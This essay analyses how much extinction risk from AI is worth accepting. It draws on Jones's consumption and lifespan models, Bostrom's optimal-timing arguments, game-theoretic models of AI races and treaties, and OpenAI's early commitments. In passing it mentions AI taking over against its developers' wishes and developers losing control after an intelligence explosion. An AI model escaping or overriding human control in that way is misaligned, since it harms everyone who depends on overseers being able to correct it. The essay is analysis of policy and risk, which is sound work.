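Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's, and let death count as zero. Measured in years of today's consumption, the well-being from a year of life is then:

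- 6 + ln(*c*) if *γ* is 1
- 7 − 1 ÷ *c* if *γ* is 2

Both formulas give 6 today, when *c* is 1. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by well-being with AI comes to more than 6, so:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − 6 ÷ (well-being with AI)

Suppose AI raises consumption tenfold. With *γ* at 1, well-being rises to 6 + 2.3 = 8.3, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6 ÷ 8.3, or 28%. With *γ* at 2, well-being rises only to 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk is 13%. In that case well-being can never exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of at most 1 in 7.

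| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk of extinction, *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about what Acemoglu's estimate implies) | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| 19% (free cognitive labour, if displaced workers do nothing else) | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Twofold | 10% | 7.7% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 14% |

The choice of *γ* hardly matters for modest gains, but for enormous ones it matters more than the size of the gain. When *γ* is 2, doubling consumption justifies more than half the risk that unlimited consumption would, so a decision-maker who comes to expect explosive growth instead of a doubling should become only a little bolder.

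Jones's own limits are lower still when *γ* is 2, because he assumes that people would keep getting richer by 2% a year without AI and so would give up less by refusing the gamble. AI that raised growth to 10% a year would justify a risk of 4.9%, and unlimited consumption would justify 7.1%. With *γ* at 3, the figures are 1.9% and 2.6%, and with *γ* just above 1, they are 35% and 93%.

The evidence doesn't settle which *γ* to use. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider values from 0.7 to 2, which they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. They prefer a value above 1, but they warn that these estimates describe how individuals trade consumption now against consumption later, which may be a poor guide to what risks humanity should run. Jones finds the results for a *γ* of 1 or less unappealing because they would justify accepting a 99% chance of extinction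 for unlimited wealth.

### When a lone decision-maker would stop

Jones also considers a decision-maker who can switch the AI off after a while. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to another increase in consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and the decision-maker should switch the AI off.

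If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and *γ* is 1, the decision-maker should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold in that time, and humanity runs a one in three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, the AI should be used for only four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the decision-maker should never switch the AI on, for either value of *γ*. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Few people could claim to know which is closer to the truth, but when *γ* is 1, the difference between them determines whether the AI should be used for 40 years or not at all.

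The same reasoning implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor ones. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept at most a 26% risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept only about 6%, and someone who consumes a hundred times the average about 1 in 800.

The founders of AI companies are presumably close to that last case. If so, the things they could buy for themselves can't explain a willingness to run a risk of several per cent. They may think the risk is much smaller, want the benefits for other people, or care about something other than consumption. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he suspects glory and ambition drive Amodei more than strictly commercial incentives do. This is a guess, but it is more consistent with the arithmetic than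 greed is.

### Longer lives

All these limits rise sharply if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that it halves the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts the future by 1% a year. Adding the chance of dying to the discount, each year counts for 2% less than the one before without AI, and 1.5% less with it. A lifetime at a constant level of well-being is then worth as much as 50 undiscounted years (1 ÷ 0.02) without AI and 67 (1 ÷ 0.015) with it. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so longer life alone would justify up to a 25% risk of extinction.

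With growth of 10% a year as well, the limit is 29% if *γ* is 2 and 26.5% if *γ* is 3. For a cautious decision-maker, then, nearly all of the case for taking a large risk comes from medicine. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because longer life and lower extinction risk are both ways of avoiding death.

This matters for the claim that AI is too valuable to restrain, because a tenfold larger economy and a doubled lifespan need not come from the same AI. If narrower systems could find the cures with little danger, the only remaining reason to build a dangerous system would again be higher consumption, and the acceptable risk would return to a few per cent.

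### What to spend on reducing the risk

A risk worth taking can still be worth reducing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much it is worth paying to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). By comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

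How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

These inputs are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, spending nothing would be best if the initial risk were only 0.1%.

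For the United States, 8.1% of GDP is about $2.3 trillion a year, over three times what the four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Safety research probably couldn't use that much. But a country could also spend part of the sum by developing AI more slowly, since lost output is a cost too, as it was during the pandemic.

None of this depends on caring about people who don't yet exist. Jones counts only people alive today, and including one future generation of the same size would raise the main figure from 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people now.

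Jones's 1% is also lower than the median estimate of existential risk from AI in the large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone with a *γ* of 2 who believed the 5% estimate would find the risk just acceptable for unlimited consumption but just too high for growth of 10% a year. If they believed the 10% estimate, they should refuse both, unless they also expected AI to lengthen lives considerably.

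### What waiting costs

The comparison so far has mostly been between building AI and never building it. A lone decision-maker could also wait until AI was safer and collect the gains later. Jones notes that delay may be the best choice while the risk can still fall.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made two well-known arguments about delay that seem to point in opposite directions. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he supposed that humanity might one day settle other star systems, in which case each second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, even on a conservative estimate. He still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would lose a minute fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one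 percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

That conclusion requires giving full weight to people who may never be born. The 2003 essay pointed out that someone who cares only about people alive now should also want speed, because people who die while waiting get nothing from the delay.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out this second position in detail. Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because 170,000 people already die every day. He supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only alternative is never to build it, building it raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40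 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% follows almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker wait while safety work reduces the risk. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
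| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

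Some of these answers are sensitive to the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and not falling, the best choice in the table is to build superintelligence at once. With the future discounted by 3% a year, the best choice is never to build it. Also assuming that life afterwards would be twice as good makes building it at once the best choice again.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study it directly. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing before full deployment, for a few months or a few years in many of his scenarios. His case for speed thus includes some restraint, at the point when developers are closest to profiting from the system. If medicine made large gains without superintelligence, the best delay could be much longer. For example, he says it might make sense to wait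 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

### A problem with the death rate

The delays Bostrom calculates are probably too short, even if only people now alive count. His models give everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than his models assume.

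In his simplest timing model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m*₁ is the chance afterwards (0.07%), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105. With Bostrom's death rate, the decision-maker should launch once the risk has fallen to 19%. With the present death rate, they should wait until it is about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the eight-month wait in the table becomes several years, even though the death rate of people now alive will rise as they get older.

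### How much safer must a year make us?

The dispute is easier to judge if we ask how many percentage points a one-year delay must take off the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. The answers below use Jones's values for life and consumption, 40 remaining years of life, and Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans. They apply when the risk is low; a somewhat smaller reduction is enough when it is high, because fewer people would live to benefit from an early launch.

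| What the delay postpones | Reduction in risk that makes up for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| A 1% rise in consumption | 0.004 points |
| A tenfold rise in consumption | 0.3 points (*γ* = 2) to 0.7 points (*γ* = 1) |
| An end to ageing, for people now alive | About 0.7 points at the present death rate, 2.4 at Bostrom's |
| Humanity's whole future, if nothing else threatens it | 0.0000001 points |

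The second row supports the reply that waiting loses little if the gains still come. A year without a tenfold rise in consumption is a real loss, but it is one year out of 40, and people spend it living as they do now. Carlsmith takes a similar view. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI a good deal, even after counting what the delay would cost people alive today. (The reply assumes that the gains will still be there, which a decision-maker with rivals could not count on.)

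The third row is the strongest objection to this reply, because people who die during the delay never receive the gains. Waiting can still be justified, though. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes one percentage point, which is enough to justify waiting in every row of the table except at Bostrom's higher death rate. If the risk is 1%, the first year removes 0.1 points, which is too little to justify postponing a tenfold rise in consumption or an end to ageing.

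The bottom row needs correcting because other things could also wipe out humanity during the delay. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that background danger against the risk of launching too early. If the background danger were 0.1% a year, a year's wait would have to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more.

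Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's model to include the option of pausing for safety work. In August 2025, Houlden corrected a coding error in the first set of results and found that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

All of these models assume a rate at which waiting makes AI safer, but nobody has measured that rate, and it could even be negative. Bostrom lists ways a pause might backfire: development might move to less scrupulous places or to the military, and faster chips might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended. He also warns that a brief pause could turn into a permanent ban. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some apply much less to a decision-maker with no rivals.

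### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, although it considers an operation on everybody at once. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks agreement from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

He also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes they want. He thinks that if most people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not answer 95%, or even 1%, and would probably find the question absurd. He may well be right, but he offers no survey, and people might answer differently if they were ill.

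Bostrom's own analysis strengthens the objection. He points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should want superintelligence sooner, while those who are young and comfortable should prefer to wait. Any single level of risk would therefore impose on some people a risk they would refuse. Average life expectancy also hides how harm is distributed, since it is the same whether AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill a tenth of the population. Jones notes that his model also treats these two cases as equal, but that many people intuitively see them as different, which could justify lower limits on risk.

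In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for acceleration, regardless of its caveats. Bostrom replied that he sees counting only the interests of people now alive as one part of a more plausible view, not as the position he would endorse all things considered.

Not everyone would consent to waiting, either. A majority that voted to delay superintelligence by ten years would be deciding for a cancer patient who would rather take the risk. Still, most legal systems treat exposing people to a new danger differently from failing to rescue them from an old one. A drug company is not allowed to give an untested drug to a whole town without the residents' consent, even if it expects the average resident to live longer.

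## Does a larger prize make an agreement to slow down harder to keep?

If a decision-maker pauses alone, a rival may take the gains from AI. The obvious remedy is an agreement under which everyone waits. Nobody could compel the United States or China to keep such an agreement, so it would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. It is only partly true that the temptation to break it grows with the value of AI.

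### The temptation to cheat

Game theorists call the basic problem a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose whether to hold back or to race. Each country gets:

- *R* if both hold back
- *P* if both race
- *T* if it races while the other holds back

*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. A country that holds back while the other races gets even less than *P*. If the countries choose only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get *P*, although both would prefer *R*.

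If they face the same choice again and again, each can threaten to retaliate. In the simplest version, a country holds back for as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has cheated. A cheat then gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, instead of *R* in every round. Let *w* be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with this one. Holding back is worth *R* ÷ (1 − *w*) in total and cheating is worth *T* + *wP* ÷ (1 − *w*), so restraint lasts if:

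*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

Suppose *R* is 10 and *P* is 4.

| Gain from racing alone (*T*) | Weight on the future needed for restraint to last |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

A country that gives next year 90% as much weight as this year would keep the agreement if *T* were 12 or 30, but not if *T* were 100.

Multiplying every payoff by a thousand, so that *T* is 12,000, *R* is 10,000 and *P* is 4,000, leaves the weight needed at 0.25. So does adding the same amount to all three payoffs. AI could therefore become a thousand times more valuable without making the agreement harder to keep, as long as the value of every outcome rose in proportion. A rise in *T* alone, which is the first-mover advantage, does make the agreement harder to keep.

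Many of the gains people expect from AI would reach others besides the winner. A cancer drug also helps patients in countries that didn't discover it, and Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the gain suggests such spillover is normal. Useful tools, automated office work and even explosive growth might therefore raise all three payoffs. An intelligence explosion that let the leader pull away would mostly raise *T*.

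An enormous prize could even weaken the temptation to break the agreement, if governments cared only about how well their people live. Suppose the winner's people became a hundred times richer and the loser's ten times richer. On Jones's formulas, with a risk aversion (*γ*) of 2, coming first instead of second would justify an extra extinction risk of only 1.3%, because the tenfold gain already provides nearly all the well-being that money can add. With a *γ* of 1, it would justify 22%. But governments also care about military power relative to their rivals, which both sides cannot gain at once.

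### When nobody can punish the winner

The weight on the future depends on both patience and the chance that the game will end. Suppose a government discounts next year by 5% and sees a 10% chance each year that somebody builds an AI that settles the contest for good. Its weight is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86. If it puts the chance at 30%, the weight is 0.67, which is too low to sustain restraint when *T* is 30. Governments that expect AGI soon should therefore find an agreement harder to keep, even if they expect to gain no more from it than other governments do.

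Faster detection makes the agreement easier to keep. If inspectors can catch a cheat within three months instead of a year, the cheat gets *T* for a quarter as long, and the weight from one round to the next rises from 0.86 to 0.96. That is enough to sustain the agreement even when *T* is 100. But faster detection helps only if the gain from cheating builds up gradually, because quarterly inspections come too late if a cheat can win outright in three months.

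To deter cheating, retaliation must also harm the country that cheats. Suppose that country gets so far ahead that it no longer matters whether the other country races. It then gets *T* in every round instead of once. Since *T* is larger than *R*, cheating is the better choice however patient the country is, even when *T* is only 12.

In practice, a country would not know whether it would be punished for cheating. With a weight of 0.9, holding back forever is worth 100. If *T* is 12, cheating is worth 48 with punishment and 120 without, so a country should cheat if it thinks it has more than a 72% chance of escaping punishment. If *T* is 30, a 15% chance is enough.

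### What a head start is worth

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries in which the first to reach AGI has an advantage. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner gets *A*, and the other country, which can adopt AGI later, gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the danger of a catastrophe.

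Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), and the outcome depends on whether this is more or less than *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%. Accelerating alone raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. Each country's payoffs are then:

| | If the danger costs 5 | If the danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
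| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 53 | 38 |

When the harm from the danger is 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 20, neither gains by accelerating if the other holds back, so an agreement would hold without any threat of retaliation as long as the countries trust each other. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because a payoff of 50 is better than 38. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

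In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back too is at least 12 ÷ *c*, where *c* is the loss from the danger. This threshold is 60% if the loss is 20 and 12% if it is 100. If the loss is 5, the threshold is above 100%, so no amount of trust is enough.

Adding 1,000 to both *A* and *B* would change none of these answers, because the prize affects the decision only through the gap between first and second place.

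The model assumes that one accelerating country causes all of the danger and a second adds none, so a country whose rival is already racing can join in at no extra risk. Abraham and colleagues mention that this assumption could be changed, and changing it makes a large difference. If the second country added as much danger as the first, with a danger of 20 each, both accelerating would leave each country with 30. A country that held back while the other accelerated would still get 38, so each should hold back whatever its rival did. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, because a second reckless project creates another chance of disaster, but some disasters could happen only once.

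Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, earning some income each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the danger costs 5, and a country earns 3 a round if both hold back, 2 if both race and 4 if it races alone. If each country would respond to the other's racing by racing in every later round, restraint lasts when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round but not when it has a 50% chance. When AGI is close, the future income a country would lose by ending cooperation is too small to deter it from racing.

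Companies face a similar problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, list five things that make it more likely that AI companies will cooperate on safety:

- They trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if they cooperate.
- A company that holds back alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that exploits the others' restraint doesn't gain much.
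- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The third condition is easy to overlook. In the example with a danger of 20, a country that holds back alone gets 38. If its allies promised compensation that raised this to 48, the trust it needed would fall from 60% to 20%. Insuring a cautious country against betrayal can therefore help about as much as making betrayal less profitable.

Askell and colleagues also doubt that coming first is always an advantage. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see how regulators respond. They add that companies may keep competing for the lead for as long as the industry exists, with no final winner. In that case, companies would still be tempted to hurry, but their rivals could always retaliate.

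### Racing at an expected loss

In the RAND model, a large enough danger makes restraint possible. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that players will race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, and that a larger danger does nothing to stop them.

Tan's two players are both close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the AI is safe, and if it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000. The expected results are:

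- Deploy first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130
- Wait while the rival deploys: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200
- Nobody deploys: 0

A player who expects its rival to deploy should deploy first, at an expected loss of 130, because waiting would be worse by 70. The catastrophe lowers both expected payoffs by the same amount, so the gap would still be 70 if the loss from the catastrophe were a million instead of 1,000. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and a worse catastrophe would raise only the upper end.

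The two models differ mainly in what the players expect of each other. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that have yet to choose, while Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate. Tan's players therefore have zero trust that the other will hold back, and at zero trust racing is also the best choice in the RAND model, however great the danger. Tan's result shows that fear of catastrophe can stop deterring players once each is sure that the other will go ahead, but not that it can never deter anyone. A player who thought the rival might also wait would have to take the third outcome into account, and the catastrophe would no longer cancel out.

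Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. It then expects that going first would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to hurry. Tan thinks this describes the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei. If so, part of their motive for racing has nothing to do with AI's economic value.

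Tan suggests two remedies. One is to make developers post a large deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed AI that no independent body had certified as safe. To align private decisions with the common interest, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, which Tan admits is impossible when the catastrophe is global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help somewhat. The other is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which in this example would have to be 49%. A share of 30% would raise the lower end of the suicide region only from 12.5 to 31.

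Tan doubts that a limited disaster would frighten everyone into stopping, as some people hope, because making players more afraid doesn't change who gets the prize. That seems right for a race in its last weeks. Earlier, when rivals are still deciding whether to trust each other, a fright could help, because they need less trust when the danger is greater.

### More rivals and more information

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams of unequal skill compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

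If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If the AI isn't safe, everyone gets 0, so when *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The prize is always 1, so its size plays no part, and enmity drives the race.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, every team chooses a safety level of 1 ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and skill varies between 0 and 1. If everyone's skill is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, the average chance of disaster is as follows:

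| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals make disaster more likely because each team is less likely to win and so gives up less by taking risks. Enmity (*e*) also has a large effect. If it fell to 0.5, two teams that knew nothing about either team's skill would take every precaution.

Surprisingly, teams cut safety more on average when they can see how close their rivals are. Leads are usually small, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety until the rival would gain nothing by overtaking.

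This makes an agreement harder to design, because the parties need inspections to know that nobody is cheating. Similarly, in Tan's model, openness calms the players while both are far from deploying, but a player who sees that its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Inspectors should therefore confirm that each side is keeping its promise while revealing as little as possible about how close it is to a breakthrough.

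### The case against racing

Most of these models let the prize and the danger vary separately. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the danger grows with the prize. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm every rival, rivals have a reason to attack before it is finished. An AI that powerful would also be very hard to control, and a government that did control it could dominate its own citizens. They conclude that anyone who believes the prize is large enough to race for should also believe that racing is too dangerous.

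The RAND model shows what this argument requires. In the example above, acceleration is worthwhile only if the danger is less than a fifth of the gap in value between winning and losing. If the danger starts above a fifth of that gap and grows at least as fast, no prize is large enough to justify breaking an agreement. If the danger grows more slowly than the gap, a large enough prize will justify it. Nobody has measured how the danger changes with the gap. Governments would also have to believe in both the prize and the danger, because a leader who believes in the prize but dismisses the danger will still want to race.

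Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, develop a related case in more detail. They start from the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assume, which are 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then revise these figures in three steps:

| | Racing alone (*T*) | Both hold back (*R*) | Both race (*P*) | Weight on the future needed |
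|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| After doubting that a lead brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | None: cheating never pays |

The last column comes from the repeated-game condition. It is only a rough guide, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their figures to show the order of the outcomes, not their exact values.

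One reason for the first revision is that there are several separate dangers. Making AI do what its developers want would prevent it from taking over against their wishes, but it would not stop a dictator from using it or a frightened rival from starting a war. Laws and treaties also take more time than a race allows. And much safety research is useful only to people who are able to stop. For example, testing whether a model is dangerous achieves little if its developer will go ahead regardless.

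The second revision is that the first-mover advantage may be hard to secure. Very advanced AI might give its owner power over countries with today's AI but not over a rival only slightly behind. The leader would then need a long lead, which spies could erase by stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival falling behind could sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a long lead quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

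The opposite view is that a country should race to gain a lead that it can use to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that a lead would also let the United States negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack while it was losing and that the American government would use its lead for safety. Both assumptions are doubtful, but if China were certain to race, not racing might be worse.

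Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, which is a serious gap because Tan describes that situation. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rivals less likely to race by holding back. If they were right that the race had not yet begun in July 2025, declaring one could have started it. They based that view on governments' relatively low investment in the most advanced AI and on the fact that researchers still moved between countries.

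### War and peace

A race could also lead to war, a risk that Rendall and colleagues examined in October 2026. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their paper is not independent of that one, but it covers military questions that the models leave out.

One danger is that governments would hand over more military decisions to AI to react faster. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to help it retaliate even if a first strike had killed its leaders, and a weaker nuclear state that feared such a strike might be tempted to automate launches too. Governments would also find it hard to judge who was ahead, because they can't count an opponent's AI the way they count its missiles, and one side may have secretly hacked the other's systems. Both could then enter a war expecting to win.

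A country that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. Taiwan is another possible trigger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

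AI could also make peace easier to keep. If it made everyone much richer, countries would have less to fight over. It could also help inspectors monitor arms agreements. These benefits don't depend on one country reaching advanced AI first.

The threat of attack could keep states to an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage any project close to superintelligence, first covertly and then with missiles if necessary. This would solve the problem that the winner could not be punished afterwards, because other states would act before anyone won.

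But the punishment might start the war it was meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better security could rule out sabotage and leave missiles as the only option, and that a government might bomb the wrong data centre. Deterrence would probably also be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train dangerous AI without large data centres that are easy to find and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain undecided about whether states should try deterrence.

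### Barrett's theorem

The race models mostly involve two players, but many countries might have to join a treaty on AI. The economist Scott Barrett studied treaties among many countries in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He found that many countries join only when cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve on their own, and that only a few join when it would achieve much more.

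In a simplified version, 100 identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut benefits every country, including the one that makes it, by *b*. Members of the treaty cut pollution if that makes them better off as a group, and any country may leave.

| Benefit of one cut to each country (*b*) | Total gain if all 100 cut | Members of a stable treaty | Gain the treaty achieves |
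|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| 1.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 39,000 | 3 | 1,170 |

When *b* is 4, three members each gain 12 from their joint cuts, which is enough for them to continue without anyone else. A fourth member could therefore leave, save 10 and lose only 4. When *b* is 0.11, the 91 members each gain just over 10. If one left, the other 90 would each gain only 9.9 and would all stop, so each member has a reason to stay.

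As in the repeated game, the number of countries that join the treaty depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, so multiplying all the costs and benefits by the same number would not change how many join.

This is discouraging for AI if the stakes are as high as many people believe, but the comparison with pollution is imperfect. Only a few countries can currently build the most capable AI, so a treaty between two or three of them might cover most of the world's dangerous AI development, whereas a pollution treaty with three members out of 100 is a failure.

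A country that leaves a pollution treaty still benefits from the cleaner air that the remaining members provide. But if a leading country left an AI treaty, the others would probably start racing again, because their restraint would give it a head start. Knowing this, each member would have a reason to stay unless it expected to win before the others could catch up.

A partial treaty is less useful for AI, though. If three countries cut pollution, the air is a little cleaner whatever the other 97 do, but a single country outside an AI treaty could cause a disaster that affected everyone. Members would therefore need a way to put pressure on outsiders. Barrett has credited trade restrictions with much of the success of the ozone treaty, and the countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to any country that didn't join.

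## What have AI companies given up for safety when money was at stake?

AI companies made their strongest promises of restraint when they had little revenue to lose. Some evidence of whether money weakens restraint comes from how they treated those promises as more money was at stake, and from what they have given up for safety since.

### Promises from before the money

OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it published its Charter in April 2018. It promised that if another careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

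Keeping this promise would require OpenAI to give up first place when it was worth most. But OpenAI left only itself to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough for the promise to apply. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that very powerful AI might be only a year or two away. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic as hard as ever.

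In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The cap would therefore cost investors money only if OpenAI succeeded on a vast scale, which is also when the temptation to race would be strongest.

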